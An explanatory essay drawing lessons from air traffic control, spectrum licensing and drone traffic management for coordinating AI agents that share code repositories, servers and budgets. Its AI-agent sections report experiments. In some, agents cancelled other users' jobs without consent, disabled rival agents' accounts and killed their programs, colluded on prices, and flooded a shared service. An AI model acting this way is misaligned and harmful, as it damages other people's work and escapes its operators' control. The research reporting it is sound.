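# Air traffic control and spectrum licensing as models for coordinating AI agents

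## How airspace and radio spectrum are shared

Air traffic control and spectrum licensing are systems of rules that let many independent users share a resource without ruining it for one another. Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. Spectrum licensing settles who may transmit on which radio frequencies, in which places and at what power. Both systems are about a century old and took their present form after looser arrangements failed. They now interest people who think about AI agents, which are software systems built on an AI model that take actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Agents that belong to different companies may work in the same code repository or put load on the same server, and they can interfere with each other much as aircraft and radio stations do.

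Five terms apply in all three settings. A *shared resource* is something several operators use at once, such as a block of airspace, a radio band or a server. An *operator* is the person or organisation, such as an airline, that runs and is responsible for an aircraft, a radio or an AI agent. *Interference* is harm that one user's activity does to another's use of the same resource. A *conflict* is a pair of planned or actual uses that cannot both go ahead safely or without loss. A *coordinator* is the person, organisation or system that grants permissions or detects conflicts between users.

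### Why uncoordinated use fails

For the first decades of aviation, pilots away from airports avoided each other mainly by looking out of the window. This mostly worked because the sky is large and there were few aircraft. But when two aircraft on a collision course fly straight at steady speeds, the angle at which each pilot sees the other stays constant, so the other aircraft looks like a speck that does not move across the windscreen. The eye notices movement more easily than a fixed speck, and the speck grows large only in the last seconds before a collision.

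The collision that discredited the method happened over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956 and killed all 128 people aboard two airliners. Controllers had seen the conflict coming, according to *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A TWA flight cruising at 19,000 feet asked to climb to 21,000 feet to escape turbulence. A controller in Los Angeles checked with Salt Lake City and learned that a United flight would cross at that height: "their courses cross and they are right together." The controller refused the request. TWA then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the cloud tops instead and got permission, which made its pilots responsible for their own separation. Because of the height of the clouds, this put the aircraft at 21,000 feet anyway. By about 10:13 the Salt Lake City controller had position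 reports from both flights, giving the same height and the same estimated time, 10:31, at the same navigation line. Both were by then in uncontrolled airspace, where the rules did not require a controller to warn anyone, and this controller did not warn them before they collided at about 10:31.

Radio fails differently, because a receiver picks up whatever energy arrives on its frequency, wanted or not. *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025) quotes a US Navy report of 1899, which found that when a third station transmits within range of two others, the signals at the receiving end become "confused and unintelligible". Voice broadcasting added another problem. Each station sends out a steady carrier wave, and two carriers on nearby frequencies combine in the receiver to make a tone at the difference between them. Stations 5 kilocycles apart (5,000 cycles a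 second) therefore produce an audible whistle at that frequency. The Federal Radio Commission (1927), the first US regulator devoted to radio, held that stations needed to be at least 10 kilocycles apart. It found 129 stations transmitting between the authorised channels. Each of them spoiled three frequencies: its own and the authorised channels directly above and below, whose stations had followed the plan.

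Operators have different incentives to avoid conflict in the two fields, which matters for any attempt to borrow from them. A mid-air collision is sudden and usually ruins both parties, so every operator has a strong private reason to avoid one. Radio interference varies in degree and can be lopsided, since a powerful station may drown out a weak one with little effect on itself. Someone therefore has to decide how much interference is too much. The International Telecommunication Union's *Radio Interference* gives the international definitions. *Interference* is any loss of performance or information that unwanted energy causes at a receiver. *Harmful interference* endangers a safety service, or seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a service operating within the rules. Regulators worked for decades without either definition. Tenhula and Frank show that harmful interference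 was defined in 1947 and interference only in 1979, and that a technical council advising the US communications regulator still complained in 2014 that judging harm was "technically complex and highly subjective".

### How the three regimes arose

Air traffic control in the United States began as a private arrangement. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 had given the government power to make traffic rules, license pilots and certify aircraft, but according to the FAA's *Brief History*, a group of airlines set up the first control centres for flights between airports, at Newark, Cleveland and Chicago in the mid-1930s, with official encouragement. The government took them over in 1936. Controllers pushed small boat-shaped weights across maps and, with no direct radio link to the aircraft, telephoned airline dispatchers. Traffic more than doubled between the end of the Second World War and 1956, while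 radar still covered only the areas around large airports. The country had eighty mid-air collisions from 1950 through 1955, but none were between two large airliners, which helps to explain why reform was slow. The Grand Canyon accident sped up reform, and after two further collisions, between civil and military aircraft, in the spring of 1958, Congress created an independent Federal Aviation Agency, today's FAA. Controllers now direct nearly all commercial flights, and all traffic above 18,000 feet.

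The Radio Act of 1912 made it an offence to transmit without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. There were enough frequencies for everybody until broadcasting arrived. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes two rulings that then left the law largely ineffective. In 1923 a court held that the Secretary had to license anyone who met the statutory conditions, and in April 1926 another held that he could not add conditions of his own. The Secretary, Herbert Hoover, gave up in July 1926 and asked stations to regulate themselves. Instead, almost 200 new stations went on the air in about seven months, and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they pleased. A 1943 Supreme Court opinion reproduced on Leagle describes the result: "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." An Illinois court tried treating a station's frequency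 as something like property, an approach for which the economist Ronald Coase later made the general case, but Congress chose administrative licensing. The Radio Act of 1927 set up the Federal Radio Commission, gave it power over frequencies, transmitting power and hours, and required it to judge applicants by the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The commission had to fit 732 stations on to 89 wavelengths, or about eight to each. It moved 129 stations that had left the regular channels back on to them, cut the power of some stations in residential districts, and warned several hundred people who wanted to build new stations that it saw no present hope for them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced it in 1934.

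Airlines and broadcasters both tried to coordinate themselves, but only the airlines succeeded. The most likely reason is that a breach harmed different parties in each field. An airline that ignored the Newark centre put its own aircraft at risk, whereas a broadcaster that moved to a better channel gained listeners and caused interference for other stations. The number of operators probably mattered too, since a few large airlines dominated domestic travel, while there were hundreds of broadcasters.

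The third regime, uncrewed aircraft system traffic management (UTM), is much younger. It is the automated coordination of low-flying drones by a network of service suppliers, companies that file and check flight plans for drone operators. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, conceived it in 2013 and presented it to industry the following year. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Concept of Operations* (2018), NASA's first framework had private companies managing blocks of airspace. In 2015 the FAA made clear that it would keep authority over the airspace, and the companies' role shrank to supporting operators, who would coordinate with one another. The reason for building a separate system was scale. The FAA thought daily drone flights might reach into the millions, and a service that depends on controllers talking to pilots by voice could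 not grow to that size at a bearable cost. Most of these flights would also stay below 400 feet, often in airspace where controllers don't keep aircraft apart. UTM thus returns to the self-coordination of the 1930s, except that software exchanges the messages and a regulator writes the rules first.

Aircraft and radio waves cross borders, so each field has an international body that coordinates governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), founded under a 1944 convention, helps governments agree on technical standards. Each state must then apply a standard or notify ICAO of how its own practice differs, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*. The International Telecommunication Union maintains the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty on the use of frequency bands, and helps governments settle cross-border interference, though it can only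 recommend a remedy. National regulators such as the FAA and the FCC license pilots and transmitters and punish those who break the rules.

### Four decisions

These regimes differ, but the people who set them up had to decide the same four things: who may take part, who may use what and when, how to check participants' conduct, and what happens when coordination fails. The table lists the usual US answers.

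| Decision | Crewed airliners | Licensed radio | Drones under UTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Licensed pilots in certified aircraft | Holders of a station licence | Operators that meet the FAA's requirements for the type of flight |
| Who may use what, and when | A controller's permission for each flight | A licence for stated frequencies, places and times | Flight plans that operators share and adjust among themselves |
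| How conduct is checked | Radar and radio contact | Monitoring by the regulator and by other licence holders | Shared flight data, open to the FAA on demand |
| What happens when coordination fails | Pilots' lookout and collision-avoidance equipment on board | A search for the offending transmitter, then an order to stop | Sensors, on the drone or on the ground, that detect other aircraft |

A system for sharing airspace or spectrum can work well in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to assess each part separately. When two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, both were certified and had professional crews, but controllers kept aircraft apart only within the controlled airways. Both planes' position reports had reached a controller about eighteen minutes before the crash, but nobody had a duty to act on them, and the only remaining safeguard was for the pilots to see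 each other in time. In American radio in 1926, stations still needed licences, but the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse one. A court had also ruled that using an unassigned frequency broke no law, so catching a station doing it achieved nothing.

Weiss, Palida and colleagues, in *A Property-Rights Mismatch Approach to Passive-Active Spectrum Use Coexistence*, distinguish *allocation*, which fixes the permitted uses of a band, from *assignment*, which gives a particular user a frequency in a particular place and time. In the bands that Wi-Fi uses, regulators deliberately allocate without assigning. They cap the power, may set some rules of etiquette, and let anyone use the band. Because nobody decides in advance who transmits when, coordination depends mostly on the technical rules for devices.

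### Three questions for a designer

The four decisions describe what a regime does, but they do not tell a designer what kind of system to build. A short NASA technical note, *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024), is more useful for that. It discusses the shared service through which competing drone service suppliers find one another's flights, and suggests three questions for anyone planning something similar: which resource needs arbitration between independent systems, what those systems must discover about it, and which qualities of the discovery system matter most.

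For drones, the resource is volumes of airspace, which the service represents as cells of a flat grid. A supplier must discover which operations occupy a cell and how to contact the suppliers behind them. The service is designed for consistency, survivability and interoperability. Consistency comes first because, if two copies of the record disagreed, two suppliers might each see an empty cell and send a drone into it. Survivability means that the service keeps working when a part of it is lost, and interoperability means that systems from different companies can work together. Rios advises choosing only three or four qualities because they compete. For example, a database that requires perfect agreement between its copies may answer more slowly, or at times not at all. Several organisations can host the service jointly, partly because the participants did not want to have to "pick a winner"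 to run it.

Crewed aircraft also have to share airspace, but controllers have much less to discover about who is using it. One facility controls each block, so its controllers already know the traffic there. They need to discover traffic mainly at the boundaries, where a flight passes from one of the 21 US en route centres to the next.

Radio spectrum is harder to divide neatly than airspace. The resource is a slice of frequency in a given area for a given time, with a limit on power because power determines how far a signal carries. Emissions can still spill past these boundaries. Weiss and colleagues report that stray emissions from transmitters more than 300 kilometres away can cause severe interference at Haystack Observatory near Boston, as can cheap LED light bulbs.

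Discovery is also harder for radio. A list of transmitters is not enough, because the harm occurs at receivers, and some of the most sensitive receivers belong to users who never transmit. Radio astronomers, the standard example, listen to natural sources and generally hold no licence that a neighbour could look up. Their only sure protection is a band or zone from which the regulator has excluded everyone else. A radio coordinator therefore has to find out who is transmitting and who is responsible for each transmission, and also where the receivers are and how much unwanted energy they can tolerate.

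The qualities that matter most in spectrum licensing depend on how long a permission lasts. The 1927 Act allowed broadcasting licences of up to three years, and a slow register does little damage when licences last that long. It matters more to predict accurately which users will interfere with each other, and to enforce the rules predictably enough that a licence is worth having. In a band where permissions change by the minute, a stale record could put two users on the same frequency, so the consistency that drone suppliers need would matter there too.

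## What AI agents share and how they get in each other's way

Aircraft compete for airspace and radios for frequencies, but AI agents compete for many kinds of resource, often within a single task. An agent that fixes a bug in a shared program edits a code repository, which stores the program's source code and every past version of it. The agent may also run tests on a machine that other agents use, fetch data through an online interface that limits requests, and wait for a person to approve the result. Some of the resulting interference is easy to count, but some is noticed only when a program malfunctions weeks later.

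| Shared resource | What interference looks like | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Agents edit the same lines, repeat each other's work, or make changes that fail when combined | Easy for clashing edits, hard for failures in combination |
| Database | One agent's entry erases another's, or an agent acts on a record that has since changed | Easy if the database logs every change |
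| Rate-limited interface | One agent uses up an allowance that others need | Easy for the interface's owner |
| Web server | Automated requests slow the site or bring it down | Easy for the load, harder for who caused it |
| Computing power | Jobs wait, or crash when memory runs out | Easy |
| Market | One agent's orders move the price against others | Easy for prices, hard for harm |
| Human attention | Proposals and questions pile up faster than people can read them | Easy for waiting time, hard for the quality of review |

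Markets are unusual among the things agents share. A buyer who bids up a price harms other buyers, but bidding is how a market allocates goods, so most of this harm needs no coordinator. Agents in a market may also cooperate when they should compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

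Code is the hardest resource to monitor, because a count of merge conflicts understates how much agents interfere. Research on software merging, which *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises, distinguishes four kinds of interference. Textual interference occurs when two changes touch the same lines, syntactic interference when the combined text breaks the language's grammar, and a build failure when the program no longer compiles. Semantic interference leaves a program that compiles and runs but does the wrong thing. For example, one agent might change a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars while another writes an invoice page that calls the function and expects dollars. The two changes share no lines and merge without a conflict, but every invoice is then wrong by a factor of a hundred. *Passes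 Alone, Fails Together* (2026) checks for semantic interference by merging patches from agents that worked independently and running hidden tests on the result.

### Duplicated and overwritten work

Much of the waste happens before anyone tries to merge changes. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) studied how coding agents divide up work before they open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a maintainer's approval). Without a shared record of claims, 78% of the work repeated a teammate's task. When Sarkar gave the agents his own tool, a signed log inside the repository where they could claim tasks, duplication fell to zero and useful output more than tripled. A tracker kept in an ordinary file, however, lost entries when several agents wrote to it at once, so an agent could keep working on a task without the others seeing its claim.

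Warning agents that their work overlaps helps only if the warning arrives in time. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared three arrangements over nine scripted scenarios. With no coordination, the agents succeeded in one scenario, a control with unrelated tasks, and produced 13 merge conflicts across the nine. With a detector that warned them of overlapping work, they succeeded in four but still produced 12 conflicts. With a planner that never scheduled clashing edits at the same time, they succeeded in all nine and produced no conflicts. The detector matched the planner when one task followed another, but when agents edited simultaneously, its warnings came after the edits. In a further test, 2 to 32 agents rewrote one file simultaneously. The number of conflicts was always one fewer than the number of agents, with or without warnings, but the planner kept it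 at zero.

Those scenarios followed scripts, so they show how warnings fail but not how often real projects are harmed. Researchers have only begun to measure that. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) calls the interaction of agents on shared code a "critical void" in the literature.

Agents on newer models conflict less, but partly because they tend to work on separate files. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game in a shared repository. In the 80-agent runs, agents on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests and completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent stuck to files it had written almost entirely itself. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate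 and substantial file sharing between agents. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate is weak evidence that agents are working well together.

Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices, which makes accidental collisions more likely. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 such agents started at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work within the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

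### Exhausted capacity

Agents can overload a service by asking for it too often. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,000 requests per job. Asking more often helps an agent only until the others do the same. Broadcasters had a similar problem in 1926, when raising a station's power helped only until neighbouring stations raised theirs.

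Computing power can run out without any such race. Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. They had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. They solved this by giving every agent its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own allotment of capacity, so that the agents no longer competed for the same resources. Unlike airspace, computing capacity can often be expanded by buying another server, and sometimes that will be cheaper than any scheme for taking turns.

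A company can't buy more hours of a particular person's attention. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a software company with one human member, whose agents made 5,001 commits, or saved changes, in two weeks. One of its products merged 662 pull requests in five days, more than 130 a day. Nobody could read that many closely. Other agents review the changes and pass on only the questions that need a decision, but Groth is still the bottleneck. A project that takes contributions from strangers has less control over what arrives. Sarkar cites large studies that found agents produce pull requests faster than people do, but maintainers accept fewer of them. A growing share of the maintainers' time therefore probably goes to work they reject.

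### Fleets with one owner

An operator that owns all the agents can tell each one what to do and where to work. Martin and colleagues describe two such projects at Anthropic, both of which turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check line by line. The work published in September 2026 used dozens of agents under one researcher and took 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this. It linked each statement to the smaller statements that agents had split it into. An agent could split a statement further, or ask which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof sat in a separate file that compiled independently, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same files.

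In a later run, 1,000 agents on a newer model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. One lead agent had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a general-purpose database that could handle simultaneous writes from all of them. They submitted proofs to a shared repository, where an automatic grader checked each one. The team had a head start, including 47 results from the earlier proof, so the shorter time is weak evidence about which way of coordinating is better, but the run does show that ordinary tools were enough for 1,000 agents. It surely helped that the work could be split into separate pieces, that a computer could check each piece, and that all the agents answered to the same lead.

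Some work needs little coordination. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, then compared them with agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code. Within those parts, both groups used a similar amount of model output per flaw found. Missing a flaw in one place did not spoil other agents' work elsewhere.

### Agents with different owners

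Agents that act for different people have no common superior, and the group can do badly even when each agent serves its own user sensibly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this loss in 77 simulated scenarios. It compared one agent that served every user, which it calls the coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight allowance of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Their jobs needed more tokens than were available, in one case 288 million against a budget of 100 million. With the model Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. Larger teams tended to stall. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66%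 in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't, so a coordinator that looked only at total output would reward agents for interfering with others' jobs.

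In another set of scenarios, four users each had a bug fix to merge before a deadline, with only one or two machines for testing. Separate Opus 5 agents paid little attention to which fixes mattered most, and delivered 81% of the achievable value, against 92% for the coordinator. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, the Opus 5 teams reached about 97%, with or without a lead agent, though Paliskara and colleagues tried this in relatively few runs.

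Timing caused trouble in a third setting, where personal assistants placed group orders. One user's request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but the agent had the message in view when it committed to the order in only 47% to 67% of them. The experimenters then repeated failed runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were repeated without it.

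These fixes suggest that much of the loss came from missing priorities and unread messages, and less from users wanting incompatible things. That is encouraging, but the experimenters could give every agent the same instruction. Nobody can do that when the agents belong to different companies, and only the shared system's operator can build a check into it.

Agents behave worse when their instructions cannot all be carried out. In a test based on a situation it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Agents on every model tested soon took the others for saboteurs and fought back. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and disguised their own programs. Each model was run 120 times. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended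 in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. At least some of the agents had full administrative rights over the machine. Narrower permissions would have prevented the lockouts, but the agents' instructions would still have conflicted.

Agents with different owners already interact in ordinary products. In a summary of their study, Paliskara and colleagues mention a delivery service where several people's agents can fill one cart, and workplace chat channels with agents from competing vendors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *federated governance* for settings where several organisations place agents in a shared environment under a common agreement, and none governs the whole environment.

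Drone traffic suggests what such an agreement must contain if it is to replace orders. Rios (2018) surveyed NASA's industry partners and drew up requirements in *UAS Traffic Management (UTM) Project Strategic Deconfliction*. Under these requirements, the regulator must impose the scheme on everyone. Each service supplier must be able to work out for itself which flight has priority, and all suppliers must get the same answer from the same data. Negotiations between suppliers must be certain to end.

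### Protocols, gateways and orchestrators

Current tools let agents communicate and let an organisation control its own traffic, but they do much less about conflicts between organisations. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard way for agents to find and use tools such as a calendar or a database. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, is a standard that lets an agent advertise its skills, accept a task from another agent and report progress. Both let software from different companies work together without custom connections, but neither determines which of two agents may edit a file or take the last test slot. A tool can refuse a request, as the ordering system did when Paliskara and colleagues made it wait for unread messages, but its developer has to think of the rule and write it.

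A gateway is a server through which an organisation passes its agents' requests. Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent Router* describes one that grew out of work at the financial data company Bloomberg and the software firm Tetrate. This gateway holds the passwords for outside services so the agents don't have to, and it limits how many tokens they use. It shows each agent only its permitted tools, and checks again when the agent calls one. If a model provider fails, the gateway sends the request to another. These controls apply only to traffic that passes through the gateway. They can't account for requests that another company sends to the same destination server by another route, and a token limit doesn't stop two permitted agents from editing the same function.

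Orchestrators are agents that hand out work to other agents. According to *Claude Code Swarms* (2026), Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code gained built-in orchestrators in February 2026. A lead agent delegates to teammates that work in parallel. Groth runs one orchestrator for each area of the business and another above them. An orchestrator can prevent duplicated work only among agents that take its instructions, which a competitor's agents have no reason to do.

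### A shared payments library

Suppose three companies use and jointly maintain a software library for handling payments. Each runs ten coding agents. The agents share a repository, a test server and a bank's trial interface, which accepts 600 requests a minute from the whole project. The server can run two sets of tests at a time, and each set takes 20 minutes, so it can complete six an hour. A few human maintainers decide which changes to merge.

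If every agent finishes one change an hour, 30 changes arrive for six test slots. If each company's gateway allows its agents 300 requests a minute to the bank, the bank can receive 900 a minute while all three companies stay within their own limits. Agents from two companies may fix the same bug, or make changes that conflict only after merging. The maintainers can refuse a change or cut off an agent's access to the test server, but they have no authority over what another company's agents work on next.

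The three questions in NASA's 2024 note on the drone discovery service are what needs arbitration, what participants must discover and which qualities matter most. The answers differ for each resource and are simplest for the test server. Time on the machine needs arbitration, and any slot is about as good as another. Agents must discover how long the queue is and where they stand in it. The qualities that matter most are predictability, so that agents can do something else while they wait, and resistance to the kind of flooding in which only 117 jobs were accepted out of 2.4 million requests.

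The companies have to divide up the requests per minute that the bank's interface allows. An agent needs to know how much of the allowance remains before it sends a request, or it may learn of a shortage only when the request is refused. Speed matters most, because a check that takes longer than the request is hardly worth making. A rough count is enough if the companies leave a small part of the allowance unused.

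The repository is much harder to divide. Splitting it by file, much as drone suppliers use grid cells to look up one another's flights, can miss conflicts between files. The change from dollars to cents did its damage in a file that the first agent never opened, just as radio interference occurs at a receiver that may be far from the transmitter. An agent therefore has to find out who is editing a file and from which version, which unfinished changes elsewhere depend on that file, and how to reach the operators responsible. Agents also need to see a consistent record, since two agents that both see a task as free will both start on it. Still, a mistake usually wastes some hours of work, and the maintainers can restore old versions from the repository, so an occasional error in the record is more tolerable than it would be for aircraft.

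The companies will also want confidentiality. If one company claims the code for a new currency, a competitor could learn where that company plans to expand. The shared record might show only that someone has claimed a file and whom to contact, but then an agent would have to ask the other company for details to find out whether the two changes conflict.

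## Case-by-case clearance from a central controller

The most direct way to prevent conflicts over a resource is to put one coordinator in charge of it and let nobody use it without the coordinator's permission. Airliners fly under a *clearance*, which is a controller's permission for one aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, and the crew needs a new one to change route or altitude. The owners of a shared code repository could likewise require approval for every merge. How well that would work depends on how much the approver must know about each request and how long requests must wait.

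### From flight plan to handover

Before an airliner leaves Pittsburgh for Chicago, the airline files a flight plan with the route and altitude it wants, and the crew receives a clearance. The FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, part of its manual for pilots, defines a clearance as an authorisation "for the purpose of preventing collision between known aircraft". It normally contains a route, an altitude, any departure procedure and a clearance limit, which is the point the aircraft may fly to, usually the destination airport. Controllers mostly grant what the airline filed, but storms or traffic may force a change. They can then save time with a code such as PITORDN1, which stands for a complete alternative route from Pittsburgh to Chicago.

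The definition covers only "known" aircraft. Aircraft flown by sight may be in the same area without the controller's knowledge, so in clear weather an airliner's crew must still look out for them.

The pilot reads back the altitudes, headings and runway in the clearance, and the controller listens for mistakes. An older FAA notice requires the controller to correct a readback that is wrong or incomplete. Pilots have more latitude, and according to AVweb's *Hear Back, Read Back*, a few answer only "Wilco", short for "will comply", because they regard most of the manual as advice. This reply confirms that a message arrived, but the controller can't tell from it whether the pilot misheard the altitude.

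After take-off, the controller identifies the aircraft on radar and tells the crew. A label beside the aircraft's symbol on the screen shows at least its identity and altitude. The FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* requires the controller to keep the label there until the aircraft has left the sector (the block of airspace that one controller or small team handles) and no potential conflict remains.

Now another flight is about to cross ahead at the same height, so the controller tells the Chicago flight to stop its climb early. The latest clearance replaces the one before it. If the controller restates the altitude but leaves out an earlier altitude restriction, the restriction no longer applies, which can surprise people. The pilot has final authority over the flight, so the crew may refuse an instruction, and should ask for a different one if it would break a rule or endanger the aircraft. Controllers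 are too busy, and the radio channel too crowded, for explanations on the spot, so a pilot who wants one has to write or telephone afterwards.

The FAA's *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification* requires the two controllers to complete a handover before the flight enters the next sector. The first controller points out the aircraft and passes on whatever the other's screen does not show, such as an assigned heading or speed. The second checks that this is the right aircraft, sets any conditions for a safe entry and accepts it. Once the handover has begun, the first controller needs the second's approval to change the flight's path, height or speed. The first must also resolve any conflicts in the old sector before telling the crew to change radio frequency.

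Sometimes a controller can clear a flight only as far as a point along its route. If the crew has no further clearance three minutes before reaching that point, it slows the aircraft, and on arrival it circles in a standard pattern. Controllers keep the aircraft's altitude there clear of other traffic. The crew and controllers therefore both know what the aircraft will do if the crew hears nothing more.

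### Why separation minima include a margin

The required distance between aircraft depends largely on how accurately the controller can see them. Under the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, a controller near an airport using a single radar usually keeps aircraft at least 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) apart within 40 miles of the antenna, and 5 miles apart beyond that. The usual minimum en route is 5 miles, rising to 10 above 60,000 feet. Aircraft closer together than this must be at different heights, typically at least 1,000 feet apart. Some displays may show an aircraft's symbol up to half a mile out of place, and controllers then add a mile to the minimum when they compare it with certain other targets. Turbulence from the aircraft ahead also increases the required distance, and a small aircraft behind one of the largest airliners may need 8 miles.

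Two airliners approaching head-on at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles a minute, so they cover the 5-mile minimum separation in about 19 seconds. In that time the controller would have to notice the problem and speak, and the pilot would have to understand, reply and turn. Controllers therefore need to deal with a conflict minutes before the aircraft reach the minimum.

A margin can also replace communication. If two neighbouring en route controllers have not coordinated, each keeps aircraft at least 2.5 miles from the shared boundary, so aircraft on opposite sides are at least 5 miles apart.

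British trainees learn a stricter standard than the separation minima. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) calls this standard *ensuring* separation. A controller should issue instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through another's height, and a forecast shows that it will get through in time. A strong wind or a slow pilot could make the forecast wrong, so a careful controller stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and allows the rest of the climb once the two have passed.

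### Sectors and workload

A sector's controllers have to keep aircraft apart, put them in order and arrange handovers with neighbouring sectors. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the traffic. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Most pairs are obviously safe, but the controller has to find the ones that aren't while talking to every crew on a channel that carries one voice at a time. The controller's attention usually limits how much traffic a sector can handle before the available airspace does.

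Managers can split a busy sector between two controllers, but each successive split helps less because flights that cross the new boundary need another handover and each controller has less space to turn aircraft.

Another remedy is to reduce the number of possible decisions. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) note that controllers usually assign headings in steps of 5 degrees and can choose from about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet, which gives more than 1,400 combinations for one aircraft and about two million for a pair. They propose airspace with fixed GPS-guided lanes 7 miles apart. Suitably equipped aircraft stay within 1 mile of the middle of a lane, so aircraft in different lanes are always at least 5 miles apart. The controller then chooses only a lane, a level and sometimes a speed.

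### AI systems as controllers

Software already warns controllers of conflicts and predicts flight paths. But according to Carvell and colleagues, no operational system chose which instructions to give pilots as of January 2026, despite more than fifty years of research. The closest was ARGOS, a rule-of-thumb system that the European organisation Eurocontrol was still developing. Carvell and colleagues blame much of the slow progress on researchers who oversimplify the task to suit their preferred techniques.

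Researchers gave two AI agents the practical exam from the first course for trainee controllers at NATS, Britain's main air traffic company. Trainees practise on about 30 simulated exercises during the five-month course. The exam consists of three half-hour sessions that candidates have not seen before. Instructors write a report on each session, and a separate assessor decides whether the candidate is satisfactory in every area. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while the other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes by repeatedly adjusting and testing plans.

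In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only at coordination (delivering flights to the next sector as agreed), and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. Hawk had sent out three aircraft at the wrong height, one of them so far off that it affected two other sectors. By August 2025, a revised Hawk was satisfactory at controlling, planning and coordination, but it still failed on safety.

Neither agent had let any aircraft come too close, but the assessors objected to how the agents had kept them apart. One report on Hawk listed an unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Both agents would have received full marks on a test that counted only losses of separation. Anyone who appoints an AI system to approve other agents' actions is likely to face the same difficulty, since a short trial without accidents may include several near-accidents.

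The exam covers only the start of a controller's training, and it did not test communication because the agents sent instructions directly to the simulator. The grading is also somewhat noisy. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 sessions, some run by trainees and some by agents, and the average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The instructors were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees.

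Kent and colleagues designed another agent, Mallard, to keep aircraft safely separated by simulating each instruction before issuing it. Every few seconds, Mallard takes the positions and plans of all aircraft in the sector or due to enter it within 15 minutes, and simulates the next hour. It repeats the simulation with different winds and with pilots who respond late. It also tests what would happen if the radio failed and every aircraft followed its last instruction for 15 minutes.

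If two aircraft come too close in any of these runs, Mallard tries to fix the earliest conflict first, using a ranked list of options such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes or sending one lower. It then simulates the whole sector again, because the fix may have put an aircraft in the way of a third. It can combine up to three fixes before it backtracks and tries a different one, and it accepts the first plan that is safe throughout. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. Many of its instructions depend on events instead of clock times, such as "turn once the aircraft are 5 miles apart", so a plan still works if a flight is late.

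The evidence for Mallard is thin so far. British controllers who went through example scenarios found its reasoning familiar and its manoeuvres sound, and in early tests on a few simplified scenarios it resolved conflicts without creating new ones. It has not yet taken the full exam that Hawk failed. Mallard also assumes that aircraft obey instructions and stay in their lanes, and it would hand control back to people when storms made the lanes unusable.

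### Planning without a controller

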